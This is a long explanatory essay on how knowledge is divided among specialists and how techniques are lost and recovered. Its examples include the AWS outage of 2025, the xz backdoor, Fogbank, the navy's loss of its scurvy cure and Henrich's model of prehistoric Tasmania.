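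An interface never describes everything that a layer does, and some of the worst failures happen where layers meet. A good interface can also hide the loss of the understanding behind it. Parnas hid the storage method from the other programmers, but he assumed that somebody knew it. The module's users depend on that person's understanding, as Prony's clerks depended on somebody else's. If that person leaves, the module still returns the right characters, so its users can't tell that anything has changed.

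### The case for not understanding

In *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), the mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead argued that civilisation advances as people extend the range of important "operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He rejected the familiar maxim that people should always think about what they are doing. He was writing about algebraic notation, which lets a mathematician carry out a long argument almost mechanically and save her attention for the hard step. He compared thoughts to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should keep for decisive moments.

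Whitehead seems plainly right about notation, but his "we" covers two different cases. A mathematician who moves symbols around by habit can usually stop and justify each move, because she once learned why it is valid. Prony's clerks could not have done that and had to rely on the algebraists.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) quoted Whitehead's remark and applied it to whole economies. Arguing against central planning, he wrote that the knowledge an economy needs is always scattered among different people, in fragments that often contradict each other. Much of it is about particular circumstances. For example, a shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty this week, but that fact would be useless by the time a planning board had collected it.

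Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. Suppose a source of tin disappears, or someone finds a new use for the metal. Tin becomes more expensive, so its users economise or switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes then adjust too. Only a few people need to know what happened, and it doesn't matter to the others which of the two causes it was. Hayek called this a marvel and was most impressed by "how little the individual participants need to know" to do the right thing. In a later book, he suggested that civilisation begins when people can benefit from knowledge they don't have.

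Leonard Read (1958), who ran an American free-market foundation, made the same case about a simpler object in *I, Pencil*. The narrator is a pencil, which tells its life story and claims that no one on earth knows how to make it. Its cedar comes from California and Oregon and its graphite from Ceylon. Workers mix the graphite with Mississippi clay, bake it at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit and treat it with Mexican wax. The eraser needs rapeseed oil from the Dutch East Indies and pumice from Italy. The president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny part of the know-how, and some of the people involved have never seen a pencil. Yet American factories made about 1.5 billion pencils a year. Read concluded that people should be left free because no master mind directs the work.

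Read reaches his total by counting everyone who made the loggers' saws and picked their coffee. He anticipated the objection that this goes too far and stood by his claim, but counting this way changes what the claim means. A competent craftsman with some graphite, clay and cedar could surely make a pencil that writes, but nobody could reproduce the whole economy that makes pencils so cheap.

The argument is very strong against Forster in showing that the lack of anyone who understands the whole is no sign of danger, since nobody understands everything involved in making ordinary stationery either. It is weaker on repair. When tin is scarce, its higher price gives ASML's engineers a reason to waste less of it, but they can't learn from any price why tin is building up on a mirror. To work that out, they need one another and written specifications that somebody designed. Hayek himself was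 mostly defending knowledge of local circumstances, and conceded that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best scientific knowledge.

He also argued that an economy keeps going because when one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in at once. But a chip maker who wants the most advanced lithography machines can, in practice, buy them only from ASML. When a skill becomes rare, pay rises and more people train in it. But pay has to rise while there is still somebody to teach them, and employers have no reason to raise it while the system runs well without repairs.

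### Could the tram passenger still find out?

The sociologist Max Weber observed in *Science as a Vocation* (1919), first given as a lecture in Munich in November 1917, that hardly any tram passenger knows what makes the tram move. The passenger doesn't need to know, because he can count on the tram. Weber thought people in simpler societies knew incomparably more about their own tools. He also bet that any economists in the hall would almost all give different explanations of why money buys things.

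Describing the decline of magic, Weber wrote that modern people differ from their ancestors in their "knowledge or belief" that no mysterious powers move things such as trams, and that they could learn how these things work whenever they wished. The words "or belief" leave open whether this confidence is justified.

It largely is for a single layer of the ticket example. Libraries and universities are full of explanations. Noam Nisan and Shimon Schocken, two Israeli computer scientists, designed a course in which students start from the simplest logic gate and build, in simulation, a processor, an operating system and a game to run on it. The computer is a toy, and the course leaves out chip-making and electricity, but one person can understand the whole machine.

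No one person can learn everything. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig wrote that he could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but that life is too short to do it for all of them. He doubted that he could do it even for certain individual beliefs. Having struggled with first-year calculus, he thought he might never be able to follow the case for relativity, however hard he worked. A society can still keep its trams running if enough people have learned each part of the system, and different people can learn different parts.

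Secrecy is more of an obstacle. A curious passenger in 1917 could presumably have asked at the depot, but TSMC doesn't publish its recipes, and the only sure way to learn them is to work there. There may be nobody who can explain the fraud model's refusal.

Scientists rely on one another in much the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, on the production of charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. They and their colleagues spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data. Five groups in different places then examined more than two million photographs to find 47 relevant events. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. None of them could have done the theoretical work that the result might call for, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither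 group could have built the accelerator. The largest teams have since grown much bigger. In 2015 two groups at CERN published a joint estimate of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with more than 5,000 authors.

According to Hardwig, either a person can know such a result without having the evidence or fully understanding it, or the community knows it and no individual does. Either way, the community's members need good reasons to trust one another, and checking an expert usually means asking other experts. Engineers are somewhat better off. A chip designer can't judge the chip maker's chemistry, but she can run the finished chip and see whether it adds numbers correctly.

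The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that this dependence grows as knowledge does. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), he reasoned that each generation of inventors has more to learn before it can add anything new. They can study for longer, or they can specialise, which means they need partners. Jones tested this on a large body of patent records and found that, over time, inventors became older at their first patent, less likely to move between technical fields, and more likely to work in teams.

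Jones also compared fields. In those with a deeper stock of earlier knowledge, inventors were more specialised and teams were larger, but age at first invention hardly varied between fields. People in the harder fields seem to have narrowed their work instead of studying for longer. Other changes, such as cheaper long-distance communication or more generous crediting, could also have added names to patents, but it is harder to explain all the patterns that way. If Jones is right, no reform of education will bring back the person who understands everything, and there will be more and more points where the work of different specialists has to fit together.

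### The illusion of explanatory depth

Weber's passenger has no idea how the tram moves. Many people think they know how everyday machines work until they try to explain one. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002 and named it the illusion of explanatory depth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, the plots of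 films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers have found the same overconfidence in children and experts.

One likely cause is that people mistake knowing how to use something for knowing why it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks, "How does this work?" She wants to know which button to press, and once she finds it she may feel that she understands the speaker. However, *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that ratings also drop after people explain something unrelated, so participants may be losing some general confidence as well as finding particular gaps.

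The illusion could also distort people's sense of what, in Weber's terms, they could learn if they wished. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access becomes easier.

Wrongly believing that you understand how a zip works does no harm, but a manager who wrongly believed that he understood the payroll system would have less reason to keep the one employee who did. Although the experiments did not test such a case, they do suggest asking the manager to write down how the system works.

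### Which kinds of ignorance already exist

Most people do not understand the systems they use, and this was already true of trams in 1917. No single person understands all of a phone payment in working detail, or all of how a pencil is made if that includes the work of Read's coffee-pickers. People still make phone payments and pencils despite both gaps in understanding.

Components that nobody understands are isolated cases. Every layer in the table has experts, but there may be nobody who understands the fraud model's individual decisions. Code written by AI could add many more such components.

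Engineers can still repair the system as a whole. They mend parts of it every day, and when banking systems or phone networks fail, they usually restore them within hours. They have also recovered from a fairly severe failure of the bottom layer, the electricity supply. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at once, and grid operators restored nearly all of it by the next morning, with help from working grids in France and Morocco.

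## What goes wrong when expertise is divided or its holders leave?

Before the Iberian blackout, every part of the grid presumably had engineers who understood it. Such a system can still fail, because specialists in each part may not foresee how the parts will behave together. Systems can also fail because the people who understood some part have left.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of accidents caused by combinations of failures. He began it after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Another instrument's reading led them to think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency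 supply. They could probably have coped with a stuck valve or a misleading light on its own.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow identified two properties that make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means a change in one part quickly affects others, so there is little time to work out what is happening. A university is interactively complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the students can come back next week.

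Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. He called these accidents normal because the design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. He thought extra safety equipment wouldn't solve the problem, because it adds parts that can interact. He concluded that people should abandon the most dangerous systems of this kind, including nuclear power.

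In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) accept much of Perrow's diagnosis but find his conclusion too pessimistic. They agree that backup equipment can cause accidents. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen the coupling between its parts. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits how they interact, and keeps aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Engineers also don't need to predict every cause of an accident to protect against it. A ship can carry lifeboats without anyone listing all the ways it might sink. Perrow's theory therefore seems more useful as a guide to what engineers should reduce than as a prediction.

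### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power to other companies. Its data centres in Northern Virginia had problems for about fourteen and a half hours, starting late in the evening of 19 October 2025. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage* (2025). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains what happened in some detail.

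The trouble started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services use. To reach it, a program looks up its name in DNS, the internet's address book, and gets back the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. These addresses change constantly as machines fail or new ones join, and DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS automated the updates. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently so that if one fails, the others can carry on.

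That night two Enactors interfered with each other:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, which it was, and began updating addresses. For some reason it was unusually slow.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. Another Enactor took one of the newest and quickly updated every address.
3. The slow Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main address for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, so nothing prevented this.
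4. The fast Enactor, having finished, ran a routine clean-up that deletes very old plans. It deleted the slow Enactor's plan, which was now the one in use.

DNS now had no addresses for DynamoDB in Northern Virginia. The deletion also prevented any Enactor from installing another plan, so the automation couldn't correct the error.

Engineers traced the failure to the DNS records within 50 minutes. The fault had also broken some of their internal tools, and they did not get the most important ones working again, with temporary fixes, until 1:15 a.m. They had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

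The outage went on for nearly twelve more hours because other services had developed problems while the database was unavailable. One was EC2, which rents out virtual servers. Every few minutes, its management software has to renew what AWS calls a lease with each physical server, and this requires DynamoDB. Servers that were already running customers' programs kept running them, but their leases ran out, and EC2 can't start anything new on a machine without a lease. When DynamoDB came back, the software began renewing leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

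AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several remedies, and at 4:14 began to restrict incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues. All the leases were restored by 5:28. By then a separate system had a backlog of network settings to send out, so new servers started without a working connection. The load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, removed new servers that failed a health test because they were unreachable, then put them back when they passed the next one. This constant switching overloaded the testing system, which then took good capacity out of service until engineers turned off automatic removal at 9:36.

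Customers couldn't even report a problem for the first three hours. The support website had switched to another region, as its designers intended. It was also designed to bypass the system that holds account details if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system returned incorrect information, and the website locked out legitimate customers.

### How much did AWS's engineers understand?

The outage closely fits Perrow's description. Checking a plan before using it and deleting old plans are both sensible, and they did damage only in combination. The copies that collided were also of a program that AWS had duplicated for safety.

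Even so, engineers understood the system well enough to find the cause in under an hour, and AWS could later explain the order of events step by step. The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on which process acts first. Programmers have known about such faults for decades, and a careful reviewer might have caught this one. Nobody had worked out how the failure could happen before it did, but enough people were able to do so afterwards. The engineers also improvised a recovery without instructions and with some of their tools broken, which is good evidence of repair capacity.

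AWS's remedies are closer to Dulac and colleagues' approach than to Perrow's. It switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition, and promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. It also said it would test how the lease system recovers, which its earlier tests had evidently not covered well enough.

On the day of the outage, the cloud consultant Corey Quinn blamed a brain drain at Amazon in *The Register*. In his view, engineers who remembered how the old systems failed had left, and their replacements took longer to find the fault. Quinn could not show that any particular absent engineer would have found it faster, and AWS's account omits who did the repairs and how long they had worked there. But the problem he described is real, and computer scientists have long known about it.

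### Programming as theory building

The computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic explanation of why a departing programmer is hard to replace. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, rather than the code. Someone who has a theory in this sense, which Naur took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, can do a thing well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

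According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things that its documentation alone doesn't fully allow. She can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, say why each part is the way it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes.

Suppose a legislature creates a new kind of parental leave, and an office has to add it to its payroll program. A programmer who knows the program well sees that the new leave works much like sick leave, and adds a few lines to the sick leave code. A newcomer might copy the code for holidays and patch it with exceptions. Both versions pay everyone correctly at first, but after ten years of patches like the newcomer's, programmers will be afraid to change the program. Naur thought that no set of rules could tell the newcomer which existing feature the new one resembles, any more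 than rules can tell people how to recognise a face. If he was right, much of the theory is tacit knowledge.

Naur's main evidence is the story of a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code, design notes, and personal advice from the first group. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simplicity, although the documents discussed the features it should have used at length. The first group spotted the mistakes instantly. Later, other programmers took over without such advice. About ten years on, a member of the first group learned that the old structure was still visible but that additions of all kinds had made it useless.

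Naur said that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. Many orphaned components are dead programs in this sense. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and recommended that a new team discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

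That seems too strong. Naur himself went on to describe such a revival as costly and likely to produce a somewhat different theory, which implies that it is possible. A different theory may be good enough, especially now that AI can help people read old code. His compiler also kept working for a decade while maintained by people who had never met its authors, though it became ugly. Rewriting is also risky. The programmer Joel Spolsky warned in 2000 that old code contains years of fixes for problems its owners have forgotten, and that a team starting again will have to rediscover those problems one by one.

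### The truck factor

Programmers use the term "truck factor", or "bus factor", for the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck before a project got into serious trouble. Resignations have the same effect. In 1994, a user of the Python programming language reported to its mailing list that people at a meeting had objected to using it because it depended on one man, its creator Guido van Rossum.

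*A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to estimate a project's truck factor from its history. The software identifies the main authors of each file from who created it and who has changed it since. It then removes the author with the most files, then the next, until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of people removed. Of 133 popular open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, use and change, 65% had a truck factor of one or two, while the Linux kernel's was 57.

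The researchers also asked developers whether losing those people would cause trouble. Developers of 24 projects said it would, those of six partly agreed, and those of 27 said it would not, usually because somebody else could take over. In one project the main author had already left and work was continuing as usual. The estimate measures who wrote the code rather than who understands it, and one developer remarked that even the author of sufficiently old code has to approach it "with essentially fresh eyes".

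A larger study, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019), examined what happens when the key people leave. Of the 1,932 popular projects in its sample, 57% had a truck factor of one. In 315 projects, or 16%, all the key developers had stopped contributing for at least a year. New ones took over in 128 of these, and usually a single person was enough. The other 187, about a tenth of the whole sample, had no replacement.

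Newcomers who had contributed nothing before the key developers left helped save 48% of the projects that recovered. This is evidence against the strict version of Naur's claim, although some of the newcomers may have talked to the old developers. The unrecovered projects are harder to judge because the study does not show how many people still needed them, and users can often switch to another program that does the same job.

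A low truck factor matters only when a lot of people use the code, so counting every project overstates the risk. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million projects and finds that one developer made at least half of the changes in about 96% of them. Most of these projects are probably exercises, experiments and personal tools that nobody else depends on.

### Unemployment claims in 2020

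In the last full week of March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, more than six million Americans filed new unemployment claims. The previous weekly record, set in 1982, was under 700,000. Many states still processed claims with programs written in COBOL, a language from 1959. Websites crashed, and claimants waited weeks for money. In early April the governor of New Jersey, Phil Murphy, publicly appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL.

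By Naur's account, New Jersey needed people who knew its own system. Plenty of COBOL programmers offered to help. Banks and insurers still employ many, and a competent programmer can learn the language in a few months. But it takes much longer to learn how one state's program has handled forty years of changes to benefit law, and a volunteer from a bank would have had to learn that too.

The failures may have come from newer software rather than the COBOL code. The historian Mar Hicks reported in *Built to Last* (2020) that New Jersey's failures came from the website where people filed their claims, which used the newer language Java, while the old programs behind it kept working. Florida had replaced its system in 2013 for about $77 million, and the new one also collapsed under the load.

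Old systems did make things worse on average. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, the economist Michael Navarrete compared states and found longer delays in those that still used COBOL. He estimated that card spending there fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to states with more modern systems. This doesn't show that a shortage of programmers caused the delays. A state that has put off replacing its software for decades has probably also economised on servers, testing and staff. Federal money for running unemployment insurance depends largely on the number of claims, so states had the least to spend in the good years before the pandemic, when they could have replaced their software without rushing.

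Congress wanted to raise unemployment benefits, and some members would have preferred to replace each worker's lost wages. It settled on a flat $600 a week for everyone, partly because officials warned that many states' old systems couldn't handle the calculation in time. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. Legislators' decision not to ask for the individual calculation was the clearest sign that these systems had died in Naur's sense. The states' main problem was underinvestment, which included not paying for permanent staff who knew the programs well enough to change them.

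### The xz backdoor

Nobody had ever properly funded xz, a set of tools for compressing files. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, used it. One volunteer had maintained it since 2009.

By 2022 the maintainer of xz was struggling. *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (Mensching, 2024) reproduces messages in which users complain about slow progress and tell him to hand the project over. He replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". He had long thought about finding a successor, but that person would need the skill, the time and a lasting interest in the code. None of the people complaining offered to help. Someone calling himself Jia Tan was already helping, and the maintainer described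 him as practically a co-maintainer.

Tan was preparing an attack. In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) trace his activity from October 2021 and find that most of it was useful, dull work such as documentation and translations. Some of the complaining users were probably false accounts meant to add pressure. By the end of 2022 Tan was publishing releases, and in February 2024 he released a version with a backdoor, hidden code that would let whoever held a secret key into other people's servers.

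The backdoor also exploited a combination of programs that few people had in mind. It targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH does not itself use xz, but several versions of Linux modify it to work with another component that loads xz. An expert on OpenSSH alone would have had no reason to look at a compression tool.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were using too much of the processor. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he reported that a failed test login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, and that he had traced the delay to xz. By then, few versions of Linux had adopted the bad releases, and most of those were test versions. Przymus and Durieux know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

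The maintainer then reviewed almost three years of changes and found eight malicious ones. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after the discovery, according to his own page, *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024). A long-standing contributor became the second maintainer, and the project is now more active than it was before Tan arrived.

xz never became an orphaned component, because its maintainer understood it throughout. But he was too overworked to be choosy about help, and the attacker, Tan, took advantage of that. The truck factor would have been a poor warning, because Tan had become the main contributor and a count of active developers would have made the one-man project look safer.

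### When would a failure be beyond repair?

People who think divided expertise is harmless have a good case, since all these failures were limited and somebody repaired them. The AWS outage was over in a day, the states eventually paid most claimants, and Freund caught the backdoor before it spread. But luck contributed, because Freund happened to be measuring something else when he noticed a half-second delay.

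In each case, repair was possible because something important survived. AWS lost some tools for about an hour and a half but kept its experts and records. The states were short of experts, but they still had the code and machines to run it on. The xz maintainer had a record of every change, so he could check Tan's work line by line.

People can usually make up for the loss of experts, records or tools if they lose only one of the three. If the experts retire, others can work out a good deal from the code and notes. If the records burn, the experts can write new ones. If a tool breaks, people who know what it did can build another, provided they can get the parts. A failure becomes irreparable when all three are lost together, or when the people who remain can't replace what is missing before the damage is done.

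Those losses are often not independent, which makes them more likely to coincide. On 4 October 2021 Facebook's engineers accidentally disconnected its data centres from the internet, and the same fault disabled the tools they would have used to reconnect them. They had to go to the buildings, where security measures slowed them down, and the repair took about six hours. It would have taken longer if the instructions had been stored only on the disconnected servers and the engineers could have contacted one another only through the company's network. Some companies keep emergency instructions and telephones outside their own networks for this reason.

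A bankruptcy can have the same effect without any technical fault. Within a few months, the manufacturer's engineers take other jobs, and scrap dealers buy its test equipment and the servers that still hold its design files. Its products keep working in customers' buildings. When they fail, the owners lose some money if a competitor sells a replacement. If nobody does, they have to make one from scratch, and how long they have depends on what the product was doing.

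## How have people lost techniques, and can a technology survive without being understood?

In 2000 the United States government had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name for a secret material that one of its factories had produced until 1989. It was about to refurbish the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles, which contains Fogbank. Outside experts think that Fogbank is an aerogel, a very light solid full of tiny pores, and that it helps the warhead's first explosion set off the second.

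### Fogbank

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, explains how the government lost the knowledge. It had kept few records of the process, almost everyone who knew it had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained of the original facilities. The government could still recover because it had money, years to spare and old warheads that still worked.

The agency in charge, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), anticipated the problem and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new factory early, leaving two years for practice, and meanwhile to experiment in the pilot plant and look for a substitute material. But it paused the experiments when it needed the money for other warheads, and the factory opened about a year late. It also shelved the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank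 again, although a review of an earlier warhead programme had already warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. It declared a "Code Blue" emergency but still finished the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. The overrun was $69 million, with $22 million spent on fixing production, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas ready. A widely repeated total of $92 million counts the substitute twice. GAO put much of the blame on management, since the delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the delay to the programme.

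A Los Alamos article, *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), explains the chemistry. During Code Blue the engineers changed several steps at once, so when the material finally came out right, they did not know which change had fixed it. They kept investigating and found that modern cleaning methods removed a chemical that had always been present in a raw material. That chemical left an impurity that Fogbank needed. The original makers had never realised this and had set only an upper limit for the impurity. The new makers add the chemical deliberately and monitor the result.

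The retired staff couldn't have told their successors about the impurity, because they didn't know about it either, so this was not really a loss of tacit knowledge. Their know-how happened to depend on an impure ingredient. If production had never stopped, better cleaning would presumably have spoiled their Fogbank too, but they would have had a good batch from the month before to compare with the bad one, and probably far fewer possible causes to check.

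In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe. It said that retirements had made the work harder, but that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. This can be reconciled with the auditors' account, because NNSA may well have had a recipe that was incomplete. Desmond (2016), in *Chasing Fogbank*, drew the same lesson for programmers, warning that even a major investment in documentation can't catch everything.

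A better understanding of why Fogbank worked would also have made it easier to replace with another material. In 2000 computer models could not show conclusively that a substitute would work in the same way, and the Navy preferred Fogbank because it had worked in nuclear tests, which the United States no longer conducted. So NNSA had to reproduce the old material as closely as it could. By 2007 the models had improved enough to make a substitute a serious option.

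### Could people uninvent the bomb?

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge, which dies with the designers if they stop work and train no successors. The physics would survive in textbooks, but anyone who wanted the weapons back would have to reinvent them to some extent instead of just copying them. MacKenzie and Spinardi were answering the common claim that disarmament is pointless because nobody can uninvent the bomb.

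The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes Soviet and British attempts to copy the American bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave the project top priority, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although it had scientists who had worked on the American bomb, and it ended up with a significantly different design.

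These comparisons are not entirely fair. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions, as MacKenzie and Spinardi partly acknowledge. Evidence also suggests that design is the easier part. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources, and within about three years they had a design that experts thought credible. They did not have to build the bomb, though, and much of the tacit knowledge is about how to build one.

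The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers, who insisted that their computer programs, some up to a million lines long, could not replace human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the country were fully experienced, and the number was falling fast. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected a ban on nuclear tests to erode such knowledge even without disarmament, but they thought people willing to take short cuts might still put together a crude device fairly quickly.

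Fogbank fits the "uninvention" argument quite well, but it also shows the argument's limits. A rich country with a working stockpile lost the ability to make one material and got it back within eight years. A country that had disarmed completely would need longer, and the delay might give inspectors time to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, which also involves its materials and institutions. Forgetting a technique is not always a misfortune, since most people would be glad if the ability to make nuclear weapons were lost.

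### How the British navy lost a cure for scurvy

The British navy lost its cure for scurvy even though no factory had closed and no records had been lost. Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin C. It reopens old wounds, loosens teeth and eventually kills the patient. Enormous numbers of sailors died of it on long voyages.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. Vinegar and diluted sulphuric acid were among the treatments that did little or nothing. Lind didn't know why the fruit worked. He thought scurvy arose largely when damp air blocked perspiration, and he recommended boiling the juice down to a syrup, which destroys much of the vitamin C. The navy still began issuing lemon juice widely in 1795, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships.

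In the 1860s the Royal Navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from Britain's colonies in the West Indies. The limes contained much less vitamin C, and contact with air and copper during processing destroyed much of it. The change seemed harmless at the time because people used the words "lemon" and "lime" loosely, many doctors thought the acid in the juice prevented scurvy, and limes are as sour as lemons.

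At first nobody noticed that the lime juice gave little protection against scurvy, because steamships had shortened voyages, and sailors who ate fresh food in port every few weeks didn't need it. Then a British expedition set out for the Arctic in 1875, and its men drank lime juice through the winter. Scurvy broke out when they went sledging in the spring, and the expedition came home early. An official inquiry blamed the commander for not sending juice with the sledges. After similar failures, some doctors stopped believing that citrus fruit prevented scurvy and blamed tainted tinned meat for the disease instead.

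Researchers solved this partly by luck. In 1907 two Norwegians, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that guinea pigs get scurvy on a diet of grain. Most animals make their own vitamin C, so few other species would have developed the disease. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London found in guinea pig tests that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice. The preserved lime juice that ships carried was nearly useless. Chemists identified the vitamin in the early 1930s.

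The navy used lemons against scurvy for about seventy years without knowing why they worked, and saved a great many lives. The trouble began when it switched to limes. A wrong explanation may have been worse than none, because a purser with no theory might have insisted on the same lemons as before, while one who believed that acid cured scurvy would have accepted limes. Lind's own trial was evidence against the acid theory, since vinegar and sulphuric acid had not cured anybody.

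### Prehistoric Tasmania

Some anthropologists think a society can lose techniques just because too few people are learning them. Their best-known example is Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and they remained isolated until Europeans arrived.

Henrich (2004) reports in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* that when Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of tool, including one-piece spears and throwing clubs, while people on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Yet Tasmania's earlier inhabitants had made bone tools for thousands of years. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Soon after that, the bone tools stop altogether. Fish bones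 also disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, although the sea was full of fish. Later Tasmanians refused fish when Europeans offered it.

Europeans once took such differences as proof that Tasmanians were less intelligent. Henrich assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities, and explains the losses by how many people could learn from one another.

### Henrich's model

In the model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better, through luck or a useful mistake, and the best of them becomes the next generation's teacher. Skill rises if the luckiest learner usually beats the old teacher and falls if not. The formula is:

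change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

N is the number of learners, and ln N is its natural logarithm. The letter a is the loss in copying, or how far the most common result falls short of the teacher's skill, and b measures how widely results vary. Henrich assumes that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results. The average result is then 0.577b above the most common one, and the best of N results is typically b × ln N above the average. The difference in skill between one generation's best person and the next generation's best is the sum of these two gains minus a.

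If a skill is to survive, the gains must at least equal the loss. So N must be at least e^(a/b − 0.577), where e is about 2.718. Each time the ratio a/b goes up by one, the skill needs 2.7 times as many learners. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had about 800. He started from 4,000 inhabitants, left out children, halved the remaining number because men and women did different work, and removed older people who would not take up anything new. The table compares that number with a larger network of 4,000 learners, setting b at 1:

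| Skill | Learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to copy (a = 7) | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| Harder to copy (a = 8) | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |

When the network shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, people keep improving at the easier skill, though more slowly. They get steadily worse at the harder one until they give it up for something simpler. This matches the odd finding that stone tools in Tasmania became somewhat finer while bone tools disappeared.

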